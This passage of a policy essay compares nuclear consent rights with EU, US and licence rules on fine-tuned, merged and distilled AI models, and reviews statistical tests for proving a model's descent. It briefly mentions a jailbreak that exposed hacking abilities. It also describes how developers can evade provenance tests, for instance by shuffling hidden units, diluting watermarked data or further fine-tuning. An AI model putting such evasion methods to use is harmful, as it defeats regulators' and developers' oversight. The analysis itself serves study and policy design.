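For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third means 5 trillion tokens of new text. A run on 100 million tokens is 50,000 times too small. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

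If the original model is in the most regulated class, models with "systemic risk", the new provider's model is presumed to be in it too. The new provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider's technical documentation only has to cover the modification. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

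The one-third test applies only to modifiers other than the original provider. When the original provider develops its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model throughout its life. It mentions distillation, quantisation and merging as techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A small model that a developer distils from its own large model may therefore count as part of that large model, even though an identical one distilled by a rival counts as separate. Who counts as the modifier can depend on who controls the weights, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's computers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that later official guidance also links the division of duties to operational control.

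Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss measuring changes in behaviour directly, by comparing two models' abilities or their answers to the same questions. That would detect a training run that used little compute but removed a model's refusals. But a rule on derived models must also cover a model that has barely changed, because it still has the abilities that led someone to declare the original.

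Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change adds or increases risk. This comes closer to what regulators care about, but many small firms would have to judge the risks of their own work. Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler procedures for such firms and a public database of models and modifications. They also propose keeping the base model so testers can check whether a harmful answer came from it or from the customisation.

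### One base model and two modifiers

Suppose company A trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of several hundred million dollars. Company B fine-tunes it with 1 × 10²⁵ operations, and company C then trains B's version further with 2.5 × 10²⁶.

B's run used 1.7 per cent of the base model's compute, so B does not become a provider under the European test. C's run used 42 per cent of the base model's compute, or 41 per cent if B's version counts as the original. C becomes the provider either way, because both figures are above the test's threshold of one third, which is about 2 × 10²⁶ operations here.

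| | After B's run | After C's run |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047, had it become law** | A still answers for the model if B's run cost over $10 million | C becomes the developer |
| **RAISE Act, from January 2027** | Still a frontier model, but B is not a frontier developer | C is a frontier developer |
| **EU guidelines** | A apparently remains responsible | C becomes the provider |

Under these rules, a small training run by B is not enough to make B's model a minor one. For models that inherit weights, the tests mostly decide which company is responsible, and the duties do not disappear when a modification falls below the threshold. The guidelines do not name the responsible party in that case. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), infers that it is the original provider, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the AI Act does not require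 B to tell A what it changed, so Orrick advises providers to secure reports and audit rights by contract. A uranium supplier would face a similar problem if it were responsible for the buyer's plutonium but had no right to the buyer's records of it.

The New York law leaves a larger gap, because it does not require B to publish a report on its version and requires A to report only on models that A deploys. However, if A has annual revenues above $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its own deployment. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, so A would have to consider what someone like B might do.

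The European result can change if A keeps the base model's training compute secret. If B cannot know or estimate that figure, the guidelines set the threshold for a base model with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. B's run is three times that, so B would become the provider. This threshold is 60 times lower than if A had published its figure, so A can shift responsibility to its customers by disclosing less.

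Splitting the work may also change the result. If C trained in two runs of 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, each would be about 21 per cent of the base. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications add up, and advises companies to keep a running total. If two unrelated companies did one run each, treating either as the provider would be even harder to justify.

Nuclear safeguards mostly avoid this problem because the state answers to the inspectors, rather than the last company to process the plutonium. An AI agreement could likewise make each state answerable for every covered model under its jurisdiction and let national law choose between A, B and C. Distillation is different because the EU and New York rules treat a student that another company trains as a new model. The teacher's duties therefore don't carry over to the student unless it is large enough to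 qualify by itself.

### Ten parents

Suppose ten developers fine-tune the same base model and somebody averages the results. Each of the ten consists of the base weights plus a change, so the average is:

merged weights = base + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change 10) ÷ 10

Suppose ten models built from the same base model are merged, each contributing a tenth of the final weights. A threshold of 0.3, like the one in INFCIRC/66, would exempt the result. But merging doesn't dilute the base model, because all ten parents share it. If the base is a declared model, the merged model should clearly count as derived from it. If only one of the ten parents is declared, its changes to the base are diluted, and the skill it added might or might not survive. A percentage rule would therefore have to identify shared ancestors before calculating each parent's share.

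The one-third test also works badly for merged models, because merging takes very little compute. Averaging ten models of 200 billion weights each takes about 2 × 10¹² operations. The European Commission counts the training compute behind merged weights towards a model's cumulative total, but does not explain in its guidelines how to split that total between the original and the modification.

### A student of a student

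A company could distill a declared model into a student, use the student to write training data, and train a second student on that data. The original New York clause, as JD Supra describes it, covered only models distilled from the large models themselves, so it would probably not have covered the second student. The IAEA's 1961 rules had the same weakness because they covered only the first generation of produced material.

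A recursive rule like the one in INFCIRC/66 would cover every later student model. That could be too broad, because a tenth-generation student might get almost all of its abilities from other sources. Plutonium can be used in a bomb no matter how many generations separate it from the original material, but a distant student may have lost whatever ability made the first model worth declaring. The rule could exempt such models based on a test of what they can do, much as safeguards end on material that is too dilute to use.

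### Text from the open web

Many web pages now contain text that AI models wrote, and developers collect those pages in bulk. If 1 per cent of a training set of 15 trillion tokens came from one declared model, that would be 150 billion tokens, more than the 100 billion used deliberately to train the student model in the earlier example. A rule that counted tokens would therefore treat a model trained on such text by accident as more of a derivative than the student model.

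Counting the share of tokens gives a more sensible result here, 1 per cent against 100 per cent. But the student's developer could reduce the share to 10 per cent by adding 900 billion tokens of ordinary text, without removing any of the teacher's answers. A rule based on purpose would depend on whether the developer set out to collect the declared model's outputs. This rule fits the ordinary meaning of distillation best, but inspectors would need evidence of intent.

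The European Commission excludes public synthetic data from its compute totals because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. When assessing whether a model presents systemic risk, it counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded. It does not count the computation that trained the teacher in either case. For the earlier student, generating 100 billion tokens with a teacher of 200 billion weights takes about 4 × 10²² operations, at two operations per weight per token. Adding the student's own training brings the total to 4.6 × 10²², which excludes the 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the teacher. If somebody had already published the answers, the 4 × 10²² operations used to generate them would not count either.

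### A successor designed by agents

Suppose a company uses AI agents based on a declared model to build a better one. The agents write the code, test designs, choose the data and supervise the training, but the new model starts from random weights and learns only from text that people wrote. A rule that looks only for weights or training text from the declared model would treat the new model as unrelated, even if the agents made nearly every decision.

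The European guidelines may unintentionally cover a small part of this. They exclude computation that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory experiments. If agents run the experiments and apply the lessons themselves, that wording does not cover the experiments, and the guidelines' general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The successor's total might then include the computation used for the agents' research, but still not the computation used to train the model the agents run on.

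SB 1047 would instead have required developers to explain how their tests addressed the possibility that someone could use a covered model to create another model in a way that might enable critical harm. Because this duty would have fallen on the first model's developer before release, nobody would have had to decide how much help makes a successor "derived". The bill would not have regulated the successor itself unless that model met the thresholds through its own training.

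## Licences and export controls: consent rights that already exist over models

The European guidelines and the state laws help determine which company is responsible for a derived model, but they don't let the original developer or its government forbid anyone to make one. Some developers reserve that power in their licences and terms of service. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and in January 2025 it extended its export rules to model weights.

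### Open-weight licences

Developers who publish a model's weights for download cannot take them back, so the licence is the main control they keep. Licences differ widely in what they require of derived models.

Meta's July 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 lets people fine-tune the model and distribute the result if they attach the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Anyone who trains another model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must begin the new model's name with "Llama". The licence for the previous version banned using outputs to improve any other large language model.

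Google's terms for Gemma 3 define "model derivatives" to include student models as well as fine-tuned versions. A student model counts if its developer transferred patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs to make it perform similarly to Gemma. Because the definition depends on the developer's purpose, a model that picked up some Gemma text from the open web would not count. Anyone who distributes a derivative must bind the recipients to Google's use restrictions. If Google ends the licence because of a breach, the user must delete Gemma and all its derivatives.

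The Chinese developer DeepSeek used a similar definition for its V3 model in December 2024 and banned military use "in any way". A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and explicitly allowed people to distill the model.

| | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned versions** | Allowed, with the licence attached | Allowed, with use restrictions passed on | Allowed, with the copyright notice kept |
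| **Training on outputs** | Allowed, with a rule on the name | Allowed, but the student is a derivative | Allowed |
| **Military use** | Banned, unless Meta makes an exception | Not specifically banned | Allowed |
| **After a breach** | Meta may end the licence and require deletion | Google may do the same, derivatives included | No deletion clause |

Enforcement has been weak. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had fine-tuned one of Meta's early Llama models for military intelligence work. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not recall the weights, so its refusal had no practical effect. Days later it announced that American agencies and defence contractors could use Llama for national security. Like a supplier state, Meta had granted consent to its allies and refused it to a rival.

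The legal basis of these licences is also uncertain, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which an algorithm sets rather than a person. If it doesn't, a licence works only as a contract, and somebody who got a copy from a third party may never have agreed to it. Nuclear supplier states avoid this problem by getting the promise from the buyer's government, which can bind every company on its territory.

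### Terms of service

A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers has a stronger position. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gives its commercial customers ownership of the outputs but forbids them to train competing models without its approval. The ban is commercial and applies whether or not the competing model is dangerous. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not support, such as China. This refusal works somewhat like a control on retransfer.

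Anthropic enforces its terms mainly by closing accounts. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Closing an account prevents further collection, but the customer can still train on the answers it already has.

A dispute over military use showed how a government may react to a supplier's conditions. Anthropic refused to let the American government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as Tom's Hardware reports. The Pentagon's lawyer argued that Anthropic might manipulate the software if it disliked an operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. In February and March 2026 the president and the secretary of war designated the company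 a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. A judge blocked these measures, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind them "slim".

India had a similar worry about Tarapur, where a foreign supplier could cut off the fuel supply. But India was dealing with another government, whereas a company that sets conditions on its own government's use of its models can lose contracts and face sanctions at home, even if a court later protects it.

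### The American licence for weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created the first public consent right over model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published the rule on 15 January 2025. The rule added ECCN 4E091 to the list of controlled goods and technology. This entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the developer had published them.

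Exporting such weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume approval for 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refusal for everyone else. If they met security conditions, companies based in the United States or a partner country could receive weights without a licence, even at their sites in most other countries. BIS justified the strict default by pointing out that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and that further copies would be hard to stop.

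BIS illustrated the count of operations with the formula of six operations per weight per token. The count included fine-tuning as well as pre-training, so a fine-tuned version of a covered closed model stayed covered, however small the extra run. In the earlier example, company A's base model took 6 × 10²⁶ operations and company B added 1 × 10²⁵. B's version would have needed a licence for export, although B's own run was far below 10²⁶.

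BIS stated that it was placing no new restrictions on access through applications and programming interfaces, so a foreign company could still use a covered model over the internet whose weights it could not receive.

### Twenty-five per cent and ten per cent

The rule set two thresholds for derived models: 25 per cent for closed models built from published weights, and 10 per cent for models that learn from another model's outputs. Secondary accounts differ on whether the threshold was 25 or 10 per cent.

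A company that trained published weights further and kept the result private did not need a licence unless the additional training exceeded the higher of two amounts:

- 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations;
- 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the most capable published model, using the most efficient published methods.

The preamble gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10²⁵, but the control-list entry, which has legal force, gives 2.5 × 10²⁵. The percentage is also easy to misread because BIS measured it against the best published model, whereas the European one-third test uses the compute of the particular model that someone modified.

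If matching the best published model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a quarter of that would be 5 × 10²⁵, which is above the fixed amount. A company could then add up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations to any published model and export the private result freely. BIS also did not control any closed model trained with fewer operations than the 2 × 10²⁶ benchmark, even if it had no open ancestor, because BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. As published models improved, more closed models would have become exempt.

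A developer could also end the control by publishing the weights, which would make them available to everyone the licence was meant to exclude. Nuclear safeguards rightly have no similar exemption. BIS accepted the exemption because it knew of no published model above 10²⁶ operations and judged that open models did more good than harm for the time being.

The 10 per cent test dealt with distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it.

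Suppose company A's base model is the teacher for the small student from the earlier example. The student's own training takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, but adding the teacher's 6 × 10²⁶ puts the total well over the limit. The student's developer would need a licence to export it, even though its own training cost only about $6,000.

The test also extended to later generations. In BIS's example, model A generates data for models B and C, which then generate data for model D. The operations that trained A count towards D's total, though only once. This resembles the recursive rule in INFCIRC/66, but the 10 per cent condition applies again at each step.

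A developer could have avoided the test cheaply. Adding 900 billion tokens of ordinary text, as in the earlier example, would lower the teacher's share to exactly 10 per cent, and the test applied only above that level. At the price used earlier, the longer training run would cost about $60,000. Splitting the data among several unpublished teachers might not have worked, because if such models supplied the data for more than 10 per cent of the training operations, the developer had to count the training of the largest one. BIS also treated all variants of a model as a single teacher. Data that had already been published did not count.

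### Models made abroad on American chips

BIS also claimed authority over some models that no American had worked on. The rule covered a foreign model above the threshold if it was trained outside the United States on advanced chips subject to American export controls. Many of those chips come from factories in Taiwan, and the United States controls them because the factories use American technology. The claim therefore extended from American technology to foreign-made chips, from the chips to the weights, and from the weights to any fine-tuned or compressed version, even if a developer did the later work on uncontrolled chips.

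This bases control on the plant used to produce an item, as in ground (d) of INFCIRC/66. The rule did not cover a model that a foreign company trained from scratch entirely on foreign chips, without American weights or outputs, much as INFCIRC/66 safeguards did not cover plutonium produced from domestic fuel in an unlisted reactor.

A state that buys a safeguarded reactor has agreed to the safeguards, but the United States imposed its rule with the chips as the only legal basis. A Brazilian company that trained a model in Brazil could have needed an American licence to send the weights to Argentina.

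### Withdrawal before companies had to comply

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), and BIS stopped enforcing it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from an American law firm, BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 only on 19 November 2026. The most detailed rule on derived models that any government had issued was therefore in the regulations for 22 months but never applied.

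### The directive of June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company now needed a licence to export them, transfer them abroad or release them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. US citizens and lawful permanent residents did not count as foreign. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

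The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to jailbreak Fable and obtain dangerous hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that revealed a few minor software flaws, all of which other public models could also find. The company obeyed the order but objected that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models if a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

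Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company without issuing a public rule. It had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two grounds:

- a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security;
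- a regulation on exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order poorly, because a rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence services does not explain why a Canadian accountant or a French employee of Anthropic should need a licence.

### Whether access is an export

A Claude user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. American export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States, so the letter made sense only if answering a prompt counts as releasing the model.

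Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and a user of Fable never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS did not already have that power.

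The government's best reply is that customers with enough access can transfer some of Claude's ability to another model by training it on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has often accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing ordinary software. With effort, engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules on release to foreigners inside the United States exempt that version anyway. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to Claude a release.

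The comparison is a sound reading of the existing rules, but it understates the practical concern, because reconstructing a large program takes skilled work while distillation is largely automatic. Requiring a licence for every foreign user would still be a crude response, since a person who only asks for help with a letter cannot distill the model. A limit on bulk collection of outputs would address the risk more directly.

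In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority plausible and separates three things it might control. Weights are the clearest case, but controlling them would hardly affect ordinary users. Particular outputs, such as working attack code, might count as technology because the law covers information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Control over access as a whole is the hardest to justify, and the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous outputs.

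No version of the argument extended the government's authority to models that customers had already derived. The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it did not cover a student model that a foreign company had trained on Fable 5's answers before 12 June.

### How the directive ended

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that used Fable, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as Mayer Brown and The Next Web (2026) report. Three days later Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of trusted organisations and their foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.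 The government ended the directive voluntarily after 18 days, without conceding that access is not an export.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints and inventories to track. That is right about weights that people have already copied. But in this case one company held the weights, so the servers were the chokepoint, and a single letter removed two models from worldwide use in an evening. The control was far too broad rather than too weak.

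### Remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to regulating hardware in November 2026, with a rule that took effect on the 19th. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping such companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computers in third countries.

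The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company, it may need a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain one. This resembles nuclear consent, where the supplier's conditions stay attached to equipment after the sale. Because BIS attached the condition to the chips, it largely avoided having to decide whether access is an export.

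The rule affects models only through the computers that train them, and its threshold is high compared with the computing that derived models need. It applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (a measure of chip capacity), or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would finish the fine-tuning run of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations in under seven minutes and train the small student in less than six hours. A Chinese company could therefore do both in a data centre below the threshold.

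### Set beside nuclear consent

| Instrument | Who holds the power | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 terms | Google | Weights, fine-tuned versions and students | No fixed date; after a breach, the user must delete everything |
| Anthropic's terms | Anthropic | Access, and training of competing models on outputs | Access ends when Anthropic closes the account; the customer keeps its outputs |
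| ECCN 4E091 | US government | Large closed models, including many derived ones | On publication, or when a published model catches up; repealed in 2026 |
| June 2026 directive | US government | Foreign access to two named models | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| November 2026 rule | US government | Advanced chips that serve certain foreign companies | No end date |
| US nuclear agreements | US government, with the buyer's agreement | Supplied items and material made with them | When the buyer no longer holds the material |

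ECCN 4E091 came closest to the nuclear rules in scope. It covered fine-tuned versions of controlled models with no minimum amount of fine-tuning, counted a teacher model's training towards its student's, and applied to weights produced abroad through the foreign-made chips used to train them. But no other government had made any commitment under it. Under a Section 123 agreement, the buyer's duties survive the end of the agreement, so neither side can remove them by changing its policy. The rule on weights had no such protection, and a new administration abandoned it by announcement four months after the previous one wrote it.

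The American export controls also governed movement more than use. A licence could contain conditions, but a partner-country company that received weights under the exception could fine-tune or distill them at home without American approval. It needed approval only to send the result somewhere the exception did not cover. The United States therefore had something similar to a nuclear supplier's consent right over retransfer, but without the right over reprocessing. Google's terms do attach duties to making a derivative, but Google has no inspectors, and a state that ignores the terms does not break a promise to another state.

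## Proving descent: can one show that a model came from another?

A company accused of distilling a rival's model, or a state accused of secretly fine-tuning one, can deny it. In 1978 the nuclear suppliers dealt with such denials by presuming that similar plants were copies. Most language models are too alike for that presumption to work, so an accuser would need evidence. Computer scientists have developed statistical tests of descent. These are very strong when the tester has both models' weights, weaker when the tester can only query the suspect model, and weakest for distillation.

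### Comparing two sets of weights

Training never erases all trace of the random weights a model started with, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its parent weight by weight. Models that started from different random weights lack this resemblance, even if they trained on the same text. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to build a test with a known error rate.

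Each layer of a language model contains thousands of "hidden units", small calculations whose results the layer combines. Their order is arbitrary. If someone swaps unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, the model gives the same answers as before. Unit 5 in one model therefore has no reason to resemble unit 5 in an unrelated model, but it does resemble unit 5 in a fine-tuned copy. The simplest version of the test works like this:

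1. Assume that models A and B are unrelated.
2. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's.
3. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again, 99 times over.
4. Rank the 100 results. If the models are unrelated, A's real order is no better than the shuffled ones, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first.

If the real order comes first, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that unrelated models would have a 1% chance of producing a result at least this extreme. This is not the probability that the models are unrelated, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

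A faster version of the test pairs each unit in A with the most similar unit in B and checks whether the pairs line up in order. It can produce far smaller p-values. Zhu and colleagues ran it on 21 open models with the same design as Meta's smallest Llama models, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One of the models was Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 per cent of the tokens in Llama 2's own training. A single company that did that much further training would exceed the European one-third threshold and become the provider of a new model, but the model's ancestry was still clear from its weights. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

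Shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats this version of the test and takes almost no computation, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second one. In most current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, which must be reordered together to keep the model working. The second test matches units between the models using each set separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so it doesn't hide descent. The test still detected descent after the researchers replaced a block of hidden units with a wider one trained from scratch, and this held for each of the model's 32 blocks. It also works between models of different sizes. Its error rate has no mathematical guarantee, although the results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread as evenly as true p-values would be.

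Neither version can distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent. That would matter under an agreement on declared weights, because a model's sibling would carry no obligations if nobody declared their common parent. Both versions also treat a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher, since the student's training starts from its own random weights. The tester also needs both models' weights, which most leading developers keep secret.

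### Asking the suspect model questions

If a company runs a fine-tuned model on its own computers, outsiders see only the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, devised a test for this case. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect, to its possible parent and to a set of unrelated control models, and records the first token of each reply. Even unrelated models agree some of the time, so the tester infers descent only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

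Suppose the suspect model gives the same token as the possible parent on 45 per cent of 3,000 prompts, and the same token as the closest control on 30 per cent. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so the test result is that the suspect descends from the possible parent.

On more than 600 public models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived ones, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive results were correct. Its accuracy depends heavily on the controls. With only four, chosen at random from the more varied of two collections, fewer than 10 per cent of positive results were correct. With more prompts, the test found more derived models but also raised more false alarms, because it began to pick up resemblances between models that had merely been trained in similar ways. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test models that had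 been deliberately disguised. A newer method, *Stemma* (2026), also needs only text from the suspect model, but it requires the possible parent's internal scores for each next token. It also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to evade it.

### The order of the training data

Another test relies on models remembering text seen late in training slightly better than text seen earlier. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random and particular to one training run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability the suspect model assigns to passages from the parent's training data, and checks whether it rises with a passage's place in the order. An unrelated model trained on the same passages could show that pattern only by chance.

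The effect is tiny, so the test needs a lot of text, between 100,000 and 5 million tokens in the main experiments. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The test still detected the order of one model's earlier training data after the model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴, but this required 256 million tokens of queries.

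Kuditipudi and colleagues also found strong evidence that a widely used research model was trained on a different version of its dataset than the one listed in its documentation. A declaration can therefore be wrong even when no one intends to deceive.

The parent model's developer has to know the order of its training data. Outsiders can check the result only if the developer also discloses some of it, which many developers would refuse to do for commercial reasons or for fear of copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

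### Watermarks that pass to a student

To detect distillation, researchers look for traces of the teacher's answers in the student. One way is to mark the answers in advance. A language model normally uses a random number to choose among next words that would do equally well. A watermarked model instead bases the choice on a secret key and the few words before it. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a long text fits the key.

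Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a watermark for new Claude models, to comply with the EU's rule on labelling AI text. About 190 organisations have signed the related code of practice. A complete rewrite of the text removes the watermark. It is also sparse in factual statements and computer code, where often only one word is right, and coding is one of the abilities a rival is most likely to want to copy.

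A student that trains on watermarked text picks up a faint bias towards the choices the watermark favours. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect this bias from the student's answers alone. The auditor gives the student new questions and calculates how training on its answers would shift the weights of a small separate model. The auditor then does the same with the teacher's answers, watermarked with the true key and with each of 999 unused decoy keys. If the student's shift is closer to the true key's than to any decoy's, the p-value is 0.001.

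For each watermark setting, the researchers distilled a teacher model's maths solutions into 1,200 student models of 24 designs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the test detected 79 per cent of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45 per cent when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent in the same two settings. Most of the students the test missed had learned little maths from the teacher.

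A developer who knows about the watermark can weaken it in several ways. The figures below are all for the harder setting. When 10 per cent or less of the training examples carried the watermark, the test did no better than chance. The withdrawn American export rule stopped counting a teacher's computation at the same share, so a developer who diluted its data to avoid the rule might also have avoided detection. The test also depends on the auditor asking about the right subject. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it identified only 4 per cent of the students that had learned maths from the teacher when the questions were about code, and 1 per cent when they were ordinary conversation.

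Further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text hid the mark most effectively. It cut detection to 1 per cent, no better than chance, while the students' maths scores rose by about two points. A test on the students' weights still identified 95 per cent of them, but it used the exact text they had trained on, which an inspector would rarely have. Reinforcement learning and mild compression left the mark detectable.

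*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a teacher model's mark easier for a student model to inherit. It uses a stand-in student to predict which marked words a real student would absorb most readily. On school maths problems, this lowered the p-value of the test for descent from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy.

### Distillation without a watermark

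A watermark cannot help trace answers that a developer collected before the teacher model was watermarked. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen et al., 2026) instead compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. If the later version is much better at predicting one teacher's answers, that teacher probably supplied training data. The method needs both versions' token probabilities as well as their text.

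The method is very good at choosing among known candidates. In controlled experiments, it identified the right teacher out of four for all 19 students, and with one small student it needed only 32 training examples. It also identified the right teacher out of ten for seven public models known to descend from DeepSeek-R1.

An inspector usually faces a harder question, because the true teacher may not be among the candidates, or there may have been no teacher at all. The test then needs a threshold for how large a candidate's lead must be to count as evidence, and the right threshold varies from teacher to teacher. Accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent on teachers that the researchers had not used to set the threshold. When they removed the true teacher from the list, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. It also failed completely when the researchers had the teacher's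 final answers but not its reasoning. Many companies hide that reasoning from customers, so an outside investigator would often need the teacher's developer to cooperate.

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train one set of models distilled from the teacher and another set that is not, then check which set the suspect model resembles. Their test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, but they tried only one teacher and one type of student model.

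A student model can also pick up traces of its teacher that nobody planted. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. Students fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed the same preference for cats, although the data contained no mention of cats. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found that a trait generally passed only when teacher and student had the same base model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, the adapter method described earlier, so it may not appear in students trained in other ways.

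An inherited quirk could in principle be evidence of distillation. But such quirks would mostly pass between models that share a base, and comparing the models' weights would already show that they are related. If a company distilled Claude into a model built on the company's own base, that model would probably not inherit the quirk.

### Fifty derived models among ten thousand

Suppose inspectors test 10,000 models for descent from one declared model, and 50 of them really are derived from it. The test has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and catches 90 per cent of derived models. It correctly flags 45 of the 50, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,950, or about 100 innocent models:

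45 ÷ (45 + 99.5) ≈ 31 per cent

More than two-thirds of the accusations are therefore wrong, even though the test is right about 99 per cent of the time. Most models are innocent, so a small error rate among them outweighs the true cases. Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than catching the last few derived models:

| Test | Derived models caught | Innocent models flagged | Correct accusations |
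|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives, catches 90% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
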